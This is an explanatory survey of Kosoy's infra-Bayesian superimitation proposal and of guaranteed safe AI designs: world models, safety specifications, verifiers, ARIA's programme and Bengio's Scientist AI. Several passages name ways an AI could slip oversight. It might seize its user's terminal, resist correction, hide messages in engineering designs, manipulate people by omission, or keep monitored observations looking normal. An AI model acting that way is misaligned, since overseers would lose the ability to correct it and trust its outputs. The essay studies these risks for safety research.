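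The advantage over Bayesian agents also depends on how wrong their prior is. With the same numbers, the dangerous option gains 0.4 points each time it is chosen in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds more than about 4% weight would avoid that option once it knew which one was dangerous. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule protects against a reckless prior, but a moderately cautious prior would have given much the same protection.

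This environment, which Aryal and colleagues call a "trap bandit", contains no trap in Kosoy's sense, because the agent loses 1,000 points and then faces the same choice again. No action in any of the environments changes the agent's later situation, so none of them requires planning.

The agents are also very different from large neural networks. They work with small sets of hypotheses that the researchers wrote by hand, and contain no network that could learn its own description of the world. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural-network-style approximation for future work. They report that some follow-up work has begun, and name multi-step decisions as a main goal. Their agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the experiments do not reproduce the shrinking average loss in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

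## Building a new kind of AI from the theory

The infra-Bayesian agents programmed so far got their rewards from the experimenters. An AI meant to protect humanity would need a goal that nobody knows how to write down. To solve this, Kosoy proposes computational superimitation, a design for an AI that infers its user's goals and pursues them better than the user could. Its earlier names were PreDCA and Physicalist Superimitation.

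A program that imitated a doctor perfectly would also make the doctor's mistakes. A superimitator would instead infer that the doctor is trying to cure patients, and would look for better treatments.

Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for superimitation, and that the theory should also help people analyse other proposals, such as debate between AI systems. Kosoy's spouse, in a review of *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, values superimitation mainly as a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow.

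### From hypotheses to a policy

The simplest version of the design has five steps:

1. Take every hypothesis about the universe in the AI's prior.
2. Find all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true.
3. Pick out the user. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's goals, in the form of a utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using in each one the goals of the user found there.

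Suppose two hypotheses remain, with weights of 60% and 40%. Under the first, the user would value policy A at 10 and policy B at 7. Under the second, the user would value A at 0 and B at 8. A has an expected utility of 6 and B has 7.4, so the AI chooses B, even though A is better under the more likely hypothesis. Kosoy also describes a refinement in which the AI infers each possible user's beliefs and looks for a policy that all of them would accept as a bargain.

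These steps define what the AI should achieve, but no computer could carry them out literally. Kosoy hopes that a fast algorithm can approximate the result, since fast algorithms for simple environments already come close to the best policy without tracking every hypothesis. She does not expect to begin describing such an algorithm until the foundations are much further along.

To find agents, the AI has to translate a description of the physical world into a list of the programs running in it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a mathematical operation for this, called the bridge transform. It takes a hypothesis about computations and physical states and determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out. For example, if a pocket calculator is multiplying 7 by 8, the universe is running that multiplication, whatever the calculator is made of. In this framework,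 a person is also a program running on a brain.

An ordinary imitator would need someone to decide what counts as a person's output, such as muscle movements or electrical signals at the edge of the brain. It would also have to predict what the person would do in situations that never occurred. In principle, a program found by the bridge transform solves both problems, because it determines the person's response to any input. Kosoy says she does not know how this would work out for real humans.

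The third step relies on cause and effect. For example, the AI might start up in a room with its user. The user can read everything the AI prints on a terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, and no other agent is as closely connected to the AI during its early history. But if the room also contains a fly and the designers set the threshold for agency too low, the AI may find two users or the wrong one.

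*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* warns that an AI told to serve whoever controls a terminal might seize the terminal and serve itself. Kosoy's design avoids the simplest form of this problem by looking at the start of the AI's history. It also uses the user's goals as they were before the AI began to influence them, so the AI would gain nothing by changing them. But this protection depends on a formal definition of causation between programs, and Kosoy claims only that her framework seems to have a natural one.

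She also assumes a single user and leaves it to the reader to extend the model to groups. That is reasonable for a first model, but an AI powerful enough to defend humanity would need a better answer to whose goals it serves.

### A measure of agency

The second and fourth steps both need a way to tell whether a program is pursuing a goal, and which one. Kosoy's candidate is the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The agency of a policy π is then

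g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here U is a possible utility function. M is a programming language, which determines which worlds count as simple and therefore the agent's prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at achieving U under that prior.

The first term is large when no short program could achieve the goal equally well, and the second is small when the goal and prior are simple. Suppose the goal and prior together take 10,000 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that does as well as the system takes 50,000 bits. The system's agency is then at least 40,000 bits. AIXI has infinite agency because no computable policy does as well.

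No goal can give the stone in the field a high score, because a policy of doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe. More generally, a goal that rewards exactly what a system does takes about as many bits to describe as the system's behaviour, so the two terms roughly cancel.

The formula can produce absurd scores because it ignores computing time. A program can play perfect chess with only the rules and an instruction to search every possible game to the end. It might be only a few hundred bits longer than the rules, though it would take far too long to run. Since the minimum includes this program, no chess player could score more than a few hundred bits for the goal of winning. A commenter on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* raised a general version of this objection. Kosoy agreed it was important and said she expected the present formula to be only a toy model. A realistic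 measure would account for computing time and use the frugal universal prior, which theorists have yet to find.

To infer a goal, one looks for the U that gives the highest score. This is harder when the person's beliefs are also unknown. A person who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. A 50% chance of losing 20 points and a 20% chance of losing 50 both have an expected loss of 10 points. Kosoy suggests inferring the product of probability and utility, because different combinations with the same product lead to the same choices.

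Even if an agent's beliefs are known, its behaviour may not determine its goal. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal policy maximises two different utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. She soon accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. If a utility function changes only for what happens after an action the agent never takes, the agent will behave as before. A commenter found another counterexample, in which two quite different goals lead to the same policy of always repeating one action. That policy is too simple to count as much of an agent, and the commenter could not find a counterexample with a more sophisticated policy. Kosoy thinks that some other version of the conjecture may be true.

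This gap matters because a superimitator is supposed to consider actions that its user never took. Many goals may fit everything a person would ordinarily do but imply different choices about projects the person has never been able to attempt, such as redesigning a city or altering the climate. Preferring goals with short descriptions will rule out some of them, but theorists have not proved that the right one remains.

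Kosoy also points out that one can presumably infer an agent's goal almost perfectly only if the agent pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves little room for improvement. If the agent is less capable, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. The superimitator therefore needs some advantage over its user.

Kosoy prefers to model the AI as having faster computing hardware than the user, so that it can run calculations the user could not finish. Such an AI would resemble the user with far more time to think, which seems closer to what people mean by a more intelligent assistant. Giving the AI more sensors and more ways to act is another option, but she finds it disappointing because she wants the AI to think better as well. She needs a theorem showing that an AI with faster hardware achieves more of the user's goals than the user could alone, despite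 its errors about what those goals are.

### What it would mean to prove alignment

Kosoy's criterion for alignment is that the AI should approximately maximise the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. If U is the user's utility function and ζ the user's prior, the AI should choose the policy that maximises

E_ζ[U]

Under this criterion, the AI starts with the user's beliefs, but it can still learn more than the user and come to hold more accurate ones. If a user thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, the AI also starts at 30%, but it may then see rain on a radar image and pack an umbrella.

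The criterion can fail because the AI may have the wrong goal, or because it may have the right goal but come to believe something the user would never have accepted. Paul Christiano described a case in which an AI concludes that it is probably inside a simulation run by beings who want to influence its decisions. It might then try to please these beings, even though its goal is correct. An AI might also assume that running a program never has side effects, and simulate a hostile agent that finds a way to escape.

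Superimitation starts from a prior that its designers choose, while the criterion uses the user's prior. Kosoy hopes to connect the two priors through the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, an informal statement about agents that use infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under the conjecture, two such agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

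Agents like AIXI do not have this property, because each agent's prior is about its own observations. If Alice is far more influential than Bob, other beings have more reason to simulate her experiences than his, so Alice gives more weight than Bob to the possibility that she is in a simulation. They can disagree about this even if their priors are formally identical.

The argument changes for physicalist agents because, if Alice can see Bob clearly, an accurate simulation of her experiences must also run Bob's program. Bob therefore has to consider that he may be in the simulation made for Alice, and the two should give that possibility similar weight. In superimitation, the AI takes Alice's place and the user takes Bob's.

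The argument is ingenious but has weak points. A crude copy of the user might be enough for the simulators, and it would not be the same program as the user. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough to fool the AI, and that designers could extend the method for finding agents to include crude copies. The priors may also differ. When an agent can learn from its mistakes, evidence should eventually make up for the difference, but in a world with traps the AI may do something irreversible before then.

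The conjecture also applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether humans are. In the original theory, a physicalist agent could not place a negative value on a computation, which made it harder to believe that humans are such agents. If a person's suffering is a computation, for example, the agent could not want less of it. Kosoy called this restriction by far the biggest problem with the framework, and has since proposed a solution that she says seems satisfactory.

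### From the foundations to a machine

Kosoy's plan begins with fairly good solutions to the agenda's five key problems. Theorists would then develop superimitation through three kinds of model:

| Model | What it would contain |
| --- | --- |
| Informal | Mathematical ideas that are not yet fully rigorous |
| Toy | Rigorous definitions and proofs, with completely unrealistic assumptions |
| Realistic or semi-realistic | Assumptions under which people could conceivably build the AI, at least in a utopian scenario |

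The toy models would gradually become more practical. Early ones might require only that a computer could run the AI, however slowly. Later ones would limit its memory, and then require its computing time to grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the hypotheses. In Kosoy's example of a utopian scenario, all other capability research has stopped and people have 100 years to get the AI running.

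Researchers in other fields would meanwhile answer questions that can't be answered mathematically, such as which assumptions about human psychology are true. Engineers would then build the system. They might formally verify that the finished code meets the conditions of the theorems, or build something only loosely based on the model and argue that the differences do not matter. Kosoy leaves open whether the algorithm would resemble deep learning. If it did, engineers would again have to connect the theory to a trained network.

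In 2023 the work was at the informal stage, and Kosoy gave superimitation second priority until the foundations were much more advanced. The regret bounds and sequence predictors published since then are part of those foundations. They may help make a toy model possible, but none of them is a rigorous model of a user and an AI that infers the user's goals.

### Whether people have goals to infer

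According to *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, humans are not perfectly rational, and no mathematical object of manageable size describes them exactly. Any formula for what a user wants may therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. The essay also argues that a superintelligent AI would be dangerously unpredictable if the truth about its user lay outside its hypothesis class.

Kosoy accepts that people behave irrationally, though she suspects that many of the studies showing this would not replicate. She thinks it matters more that people often change an irrational habit when they learn about it. This suggests to her that the irrationality comes from limited information, limited thinking time or random errors, and is not part of what people want.

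She also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have more or less definite values, since otherwise the AI would have nothing to align with. Astronomers can talk usefully about the Sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. If a person turns out to be better described as several agents, or as one whose preferences change over time, theorists can extend the model.

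These replies justify starting with a simple model, but they do not show that it will be accurate enough. Uncertainty about the Sun's outermost particles hardly affects an estimate of its centre of mass. But a powerful AI would search for outcomes that score extremely well on the inferred goal, and a small error in that goal could make a terrible outcome score best. Kosoy expects to settle such questions by developing the theory and comparing it with cognitive science, so the objection remains open until there is a model to compare.

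The essay is also pessimistic about having the AI learn its target by ordinary training. Networks learn to recognise cats, which nobody can define mathematically either, but to learn a person's preferences an AI would probably have to act and observe the results. It might become highly capable before it learned to care about those preferences, and a capable AI can interfere with attempts to correct it. This supports Kosoy's decision to define the target before the AI starts learning, if somebody can define it correctly.

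### Whether such an AI could compete

An advantage of superimitation over more cautious designs is that the AI would act directly on the world, without limiting its effects or restricting itself to plans that humans can understand. Kosoy therefore thinks the design would not reduce the AI's abilities much. She acknowledges that precautions against traps and harmful computations might add overhead that nobody can estimate yet.

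But that is a comparison with other ways of aligning an equally advanced AI. A transparent algorithm might still learn much less well than a large neural network. In an online exchange with Kosoy and Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, one critic did not expect explicitly Bayesian methods to rival huge opaque models at predicting language any time soon. The critic thought that a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism would be a change to how developers fine-tune language models, perhaps one that made the models more cautious when uncertain, and that few of the theorems would carry over to it.

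Kosoy replied that she does not think building a safer language-model agent is a viable route to aligned AI. She thinks people have to create the theory of agents before they can be confident about which design is promising. She declined to speculate in public about practical approximations because the ideas might be dangerous. The critic accepted this but said that the discussion could then make no progress.

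Demski was more hopeful about neural networks. He suggested that developers could stay close to current designs but train one part of a system to model the world and have the system plan with that model. Such a system might be easier to inspect than one that learns whole chains of reasoning from rewards. He called the idea very speculative, and the critic doubted that it could catch up quickly with existing models.

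In her request for funding, Kosoy describes how transparent algorithms might become competitive. A theory of how learners can exploit the world's division into parts might exponentially reduce the data and computing time they need. The theory could explain why deep learning works, or lead to different algorithms that compete with deep learning and have strong guarantees.

For now the critic has the stronger argument, because the infra-Bayesian agents that exist choose between just two options. How much this matters depends on what other developers do. If governments stop them, a slow but trustworthy system may be good enough. If those developers carry on, an AI built to defend people against their systems has to be strong enough to do so.

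### Whether the theory would speed up dangerous AI

Making learning exponentially more efficient would help anyone who builds AI, whether or not they care about alignment. Kosoy gives deep-learning theory a low priority partly for this reason, and she adds that other parts of her agenda may carry the same risk. She thinks researchers who do work on deep-learning theory should be willing to keep some results to themselves.

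Kosoy's work on metacognitive agents, which would run programs to help them plan around traps, shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability. An agent that learns about computations may also learn to improve its own learning algorithm. In her funding request, Kosoy says she expects this research to produce a formal account of recursive self-improvement. The same theorem could help one group design an AI that avoids irreversible accidents and help another build an AI that rapidly makes itself more powerful.

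Kosoy's rule of leaving such results until last is hard to apply to superimitation, because efficient learning in a rich model of the world is one of the foundations, which come first. Secrecy would reduce the danger, but it would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes in the theory. The risk is probably modest while the results concern repetitive sequences and small sets of options, but it would grow as the theory came closer to producing a competitive algorithm.

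### When CORAL would build it

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* also expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. In 2026 Kosoy answered for herself and CORAL, noting that Appel might have a different view. She hopes that they will build one, based on superimitation or a later version of it, under four conditions:

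1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. Theoretical work has thoroughly tested the assumptions. Researchers have reduced them to a simple core, studied what follows from them, and connected them to fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have also tested the assumptions in practice, by building small versions of the system and examining them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
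4. Waiting for stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

Kosoy said that CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, CORAL does not promise to wait for a worldwide academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

Read literally, the fourth condition does not excuse CORAL from the other three. If another company were about to build an unaligned superintelligence while superimitation was still an informal model, CORAL would still not meet its own conditions for building anything. But the conditions do not include a numerical standard or an outside judge. Although CORAL welcomes criticism from other researchers, its own members would decide whether the evidence was good enough, at a time when they believed delay could be fatal.

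Tests on a small superimitator could reveal that the method picks the wrong user or misreads a simple goal, but they could not directly show what a much stronger one would do once people could no longer stop it. CORAL would have to rely on the theory to extrapolate. The interpretability tools would come from the same theory, so a mistake in its account of agents could affect both the system and the tools used to check it.

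## Using the theory in a guaranteed safe AI design

Designers of a superimitator would have to get the AI's own reasoning right, from how it finds its user to what it concludes the user wants. Guaranteed safe AI puts the mathematics into a separate checker instead. Developers can train the AI however they like, but they let it act only if the checker establishes that its behaviour is safe enough.

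*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of designs its name. Its 17 authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, share Kosoy's doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence in a powerful system. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

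### The three parts

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of the next state and of what the AI will observe. It can return a whole set of probability distributions if the designers don't want to commit to one.
- The safety specification takes a policy and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy will injure somebody.
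- The verifier takes the same policy and world model and works out that number, or a range that must contain it, with evidence that other people can check.

The AI passes if the verifier's answer lies within the permitted range, which the authors think society should ideally set by collective deliberation.

Suppose a neural network drives the warehouse cart, and the chance of injuring someone must stay below 0.0001 per trip. The network proposes a route. If the verifier proves that the chance is at most 0.00006, the cart may go. If the lowest bound it can prove is 0.0004, the network must propose something else or leave the cart where it is, even though the rejected route may be safe.

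The designers don't have to understand the network, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as it is when factoring a very large number.

Developers can also verify the whole network before deploying it, so that it doesn't need permission for each action. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes doing this with a "gatekeeper." AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would train the network and search for a proof that the network stays within the limit from every starting condition the world model allows. A small, formally verified program would check the proof.

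His sample specification compares what happens if the AI acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would otherwise have been unharmed) < 0.0001

An AI that sends an ambulance too late to save a patient doesn't break this rule, because the patient would have died anyway. An AI that saves a hundred people with a treatment that kills one healthy person does break it. Both results are debatable, and people would have to settle such questions before anyone could start on a proof.

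Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 4 world model is not comparable with a level 4 specification.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
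| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that fool the system |
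| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
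| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough even if the proof is too long to read, because people only have to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. A level 5 world model would be the safest but is rarely practical, since almost any physical action does harm in some conceivable world.

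### An example with three models

Suppose the cart's designers have three models of how people move around the warehouse. The table lists the probability of injury each model predicts for two routes.

| World model | Weight | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People keep to marked lanes | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| People sometimes cross the lanes | 0.09 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
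| People often step out without looking | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |

On the short route, the weighted average is 0.0000084, about one-twelfth of the limit of 0.0001. A verifier that uses the average would accept this route. The worst case is 0.0003, three times the limit, so a verifier that requires the limit to hold under every model would reject it.

Neither rule is clearly better. The average depends on the weight of 0.01, which may be little more than a guess. The worst case doesn't use the weights, so a single model that greatly overestimates harm could rule out every useful action.

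A set of probability distributions allows something in between. The designers might be sure only that the third model's weight is at most 10%. The worst mixture would then put 10% on the third model and 90% on the second. Its risk would be 0.000075, so the short route would pass. If that weight could be as high as 20%, the risk would reach 0.0001 and the route would fail.

Bengio and his collaborators have studied another compromise, in which the verifier looks for a model that is cautious but still plausible. In a simple version, it multiplies each model's weight by the harm that model predicts and relies on the model with the largest product. Here the second model has the largest product, and its estimate of 0.00005 passes. The mathematics is meant to limit the risk under the true model, even though nobody knows which model is true.

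All these rules can fail when every model leaves out the same hazard. The long route passes on the average and in the worst case. But suppose a leaking pipe has made its floor slippery, and the real chance of an injury is 0.01, a hundred times the limit. No rule for combining the three models can reveal this, because none of them includes a wet floor.

### Where learning theory could enter

The designers have to get their models and weights from data. Without a world model, they could measure the risk only by making trips and counting injuries. They would need about 30,000 injury-free trips to be 95% confident that the risk of injury per trip was below 0.0001 (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

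A good world model needs less data because it can also learn from common, harmless events. Suppose the designers discard a model once its weight drops below 0.001. If they count only injuries on the short route, they will need nearly 8,000 trips without an injury to discard the third model. If all three models also predict 100 near misses for every injury, they can discard it after about 80 trips without a near miss. This reduction is only as reliable as the assumed ratio. Learning theorists could try to prove how much data of each kind the designers need, and how much that amount changes if the ratio is somewhat wrong.

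But under the worst-case rule, the cart can't make even those 80 trips. The third model rules out the short route, so the cart never collects the evidence that would refute that model. If the designers use the average instead, the cart takes the short route at once, and it runs three times the permitted risk if the third model is true. The designers need a safe way for the cart to explore, and Kosoy's unfinished proposal for traps, in which an agent builds on a few actions known to be safe, would suit this need. For instance, the cart might first drive the route at walking pace.

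The designers also know that none of their models is exactly right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and making the verifier check all of them, which is close to the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. The designers could assume only that a person may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. If the cart takes 1.5 seconds to stop, it must start braking while the person is still three metres plus the cart's own stopping distance away. This works without predicting where people want to go, but the cart could never pass anyone in a corridor two metres wide.

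The verifier needs only the worst case to check a fixed policy against a set like this. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds would instead help with an agent that has to learn, while it is working, which of several such sets is true.

Learning theory could also help people specify harm that nobody observes directly. The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system keeps the state of the world separate from the AI's observations, so a specification can refer to malaria cases instead of official reports of them. But somebody has to know which variable in the world model stands for real cases. Experts who wrote the model would know, but if a neural network learned the model from reports, its "cases" variable might only predict what the next report will contain.

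Designers could try to learn the specification from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data fit several reward functions, no matter how much is collected. A theorem about which kinds of data are enough to determine the reward function would help both them and Kosoy.

### Which designs use infra-Bayesianism

The clearest case is the open agency architecture, an earlier plan by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes the plan's world model as something like a very realistic video game built from the best scientific theories. AI models would write it and people would check it line by line. It would be infra-Bayesian, so nobody would have to assign probabilities to competing theories. Kolly and Segerie add that this does not help with dangers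 nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple used the term mainly for closed convex sets of probability distributions. Mathematicians have discovered these several times under different names, and he counted Kosoy and Appel among the discoverers. He thought their infra-Bayesian physicalism was philosophically promising but did not want to base this AI's policy on it, because he expected such policies to break conservative safety rules. He therefore adopted their way of representing uncertainty but not their account of what an agent is.

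The link is weaker in Dalrymple's later plan, which became a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of Kosoy's funders. Dalrymple wanted one mathematical framework for both ordinary probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, which can't be assigned a probability. A footnote gives three candidates, of which one, the "homogeneous ultracontribution", comes from Kosoy and Appel's work on physicalism and another is simply the set of all convex sets of distributions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theorists ARIA funded include specialists in imprecise probability, the wider field that studies such sets.

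*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also calls for both kinds of uncertainty, and its formal definition allows a world model to return a set of distributions. But it cites nothing by Kosoy or Appel. It discusses learning theory as related work and notes that the usual guarantees concern narrow measures of performance, whereas its goal is to guarantee safety in open-ended environments.

Other guaranteed safe AI designs do not need sets of distributions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want proofs that extend down to the physics of the hardware. Bengio's Scientist AI assigns ordinary probabilities to competing theories. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore one option for the world model, and designers who want only its sets of distributions could take them from the older literature.

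### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA (2024) opened its programme with a £3.5 million call for the first of three technical areas. The aim was to show that an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee could do better than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. In the long run, Dalrymple hoped for an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simple game-theoretic model, countries and companies could have reason to agree if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

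By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the technical area meant to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities he needed. He had come to think ARIA would more likely than not have funded none of the teams that applied. Nora Ammann later replaced him as programme director, and he became an adviser.

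Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI to building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models and proofs for people to audit. She also thought an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Once the tools are mature, the programme hopes to expand into fields such as power grids, transport and medical devices.

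This is a reasonable response to rapid progress in AI, and a verified firewall would be useful whether or not anyone solves alignment. But it makes the programme a weaker test of the original idea. A firewall's specification covers which data may pass, so its designers don't need a model of human behaviour or a definition of harm.

### The largest verified systems

The firewall project would build on earlier successes in software verification. In 2009, researchers completed a proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code. In a later American military programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter with people on board. Ammann notes that the work needed for a proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, which is why she wants AI to take over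 much of it. In one test she cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit by itself, so AI can already write programs larger than seL4, though without a proof.

Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Such proofs typically show that a small change to the input, such as a slightly brighter image, does not change the network's answer. Dalrymple points out that such a property refers only to inputs and outputs and cannot express any kind of physical safety. Kolly and Segerie add that researchers could check trained agents against a model of their surroundings only in simple environments and did not know whether the methods would scale up within a few years.

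### The Scientist AI

Bengio wants to avoid building an agent. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the Scientist AI as a system with general intelligence but no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world. It would have two parts: a world model, which produces causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

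The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another AI. Before the other AI acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action would violate the safety specification, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio and his collaborators derived their cautious-but-plausible bounds for this purpose, and they list several open problems to solve before the bounds can be used in a practical guardrail.

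The design depends heavily on the AI giving weight to several theories at once. Ordinary neural networks often settle on one pattern in their training data when others fit equally well. A network trained to tell two types of tank apart may learn to tell day from night instead, if one type was photographed by day and the other at night. A system that gave weight to both explanations could warn that it was unsure.

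One critic of the plan doubted that the Bayesian part would add much. If the theories come from neural networks with the usual biases, sampling many theories may be no better than training several networks, which tend to share the same mistakes. The critic was more worried about an AI that understands a danger but doesn't report it. A defender answered that a Bayesian learner might be easier to prove theorems about, but conceded that the practical benefits would remain speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm to analyse. The worry about unreported dangers seems more serious, since a second opinion from an AI is useful only if people can find out what the AI has concluded.

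### Modelling people and biology

Most objections to guaranteed safe AI concern the world model. An AI that is free to act can affect people, ecosystems and economies, and nobody has an exact model of any of these. Dalrymple agreed that the simulation in his earlier plan would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. An infra-Bayesian version would also need many experts to check it, but Kolly and Segerie cite Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the original series of essays on infra-Bayesianism.

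The critic of Bengio's design thought that even a vast amount of AI labour probably couldn't build this simulation. Suppose the AI writes a program and asks for permission to run it. To approve the program, the world model has to distinguish harmless code from code with a subtle security flaw, which may take nearly as much intelligence as writing the program. Making the model more cautious doesn't help, because a cautious model that can't tell the two apart has to forbid all code.

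A defender replied that the world model has to predict only what the specification mentions. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Similarly, a detailed model of the human body might show whether a new chemical is dangerous to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical knew much that the model left out.

This works best when the AI's action can cause the harm in only a few ways. The critic pointed out that the variables in a safety specification can depend on almost anything else, and for a general assistant they probably would. For example, a message can hurt someone through what the reader believes, whom they tell and what those people do next.

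Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Finally, every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

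The last of these replies is the strongest, because an assumption is much easier to dispute once it is written down. The argument from dangerous plans shows only that an accurate model could exist inside an AI, perhaps in a form that nobody can read, whereas a gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit. The authors suspect that a model of human behaviour cannot be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They therefore fall back on sets of possible behaviours, which makes the system less useful, as when the cart could not pass anyone in a narrow corridor.

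### Harms that the specification leaves out

Some specifications are easy to write. If an AI translates a program from one language into another, the new program should do the same thing as the old one. But the examples given for guaranteed safe AI also include household robots, medical advice and an AI that stabilises the climate, for which people would have to define harm much more broadly.

Dalrymple hopes that people can rule out the worst outcomes without defining everything they value. For instance, one can protect someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music. That seems right for hearing, but a volume limit doesn't restrict what a recording says, and a quiet one can still persuade someone to hand over their savings.

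One sceptic asked what specification would allow an AI to change a person's ideas radically without driving them insane. A defender replied that nobody should use a very powerful AI as a general chatbot until people had solved the harder problem of aligning it with human values. In the meantime, it could do specialised work; for example, robots could install solar panels without damaging animals or buildings, and talk to people only from a fixed script. This is a large concession, because many people use AI for general conversation.

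Safety gaps may remain even in specialised work. The defender acknowledged that a malicious AI could hide a message in an irrelevant detail of an engineering design that met every formal requirement. Training could penalise needless complexity, but the sceptic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out. A training penalty also wouldn't guarantee safety, as a guaranteed safe AI design is meant to do.

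Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a powerful AI may exploit any gap between the specification and harm as people understand it. They suggest checking against several specifications at once, or using AI systems to look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Both methods would find some mistakes, but neither would detect a harm that every candidate omits.

### Proofs about a model

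The wet floor illustrates another common objection, that a proof about a world model guarantees nothing where the world differs from the model. Attackers have broken into verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

The authors give a simple way to allow for this. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the policy satisfies the specification in the model, then the real system should satisfy it over n steps with a probability of at least

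(1 − ε)^n

If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the chance that it makes no errors over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. To keep the total risk from model errors below 0.0001 over the same period, the designers would need an error rate of about one in ten million per step. They would also have to estimate that rate from observation, so the guarantee would still depend partly on testing.

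Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs. If the observations no longer fit the world model, a simple backup system would take over and bring the AI to a safe state. The designers could approve the AI for a limited period and require a new proof before it continued. These are good precautions against gradual changes, such as drivers slowly becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars. They are less useful when the first sign of a mistake is the accident itself, or when the AI has already entered a trap. They also assume that a powerful AI hasn't found a way to keep the observations looking normal.

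### How much of the theory this route needs

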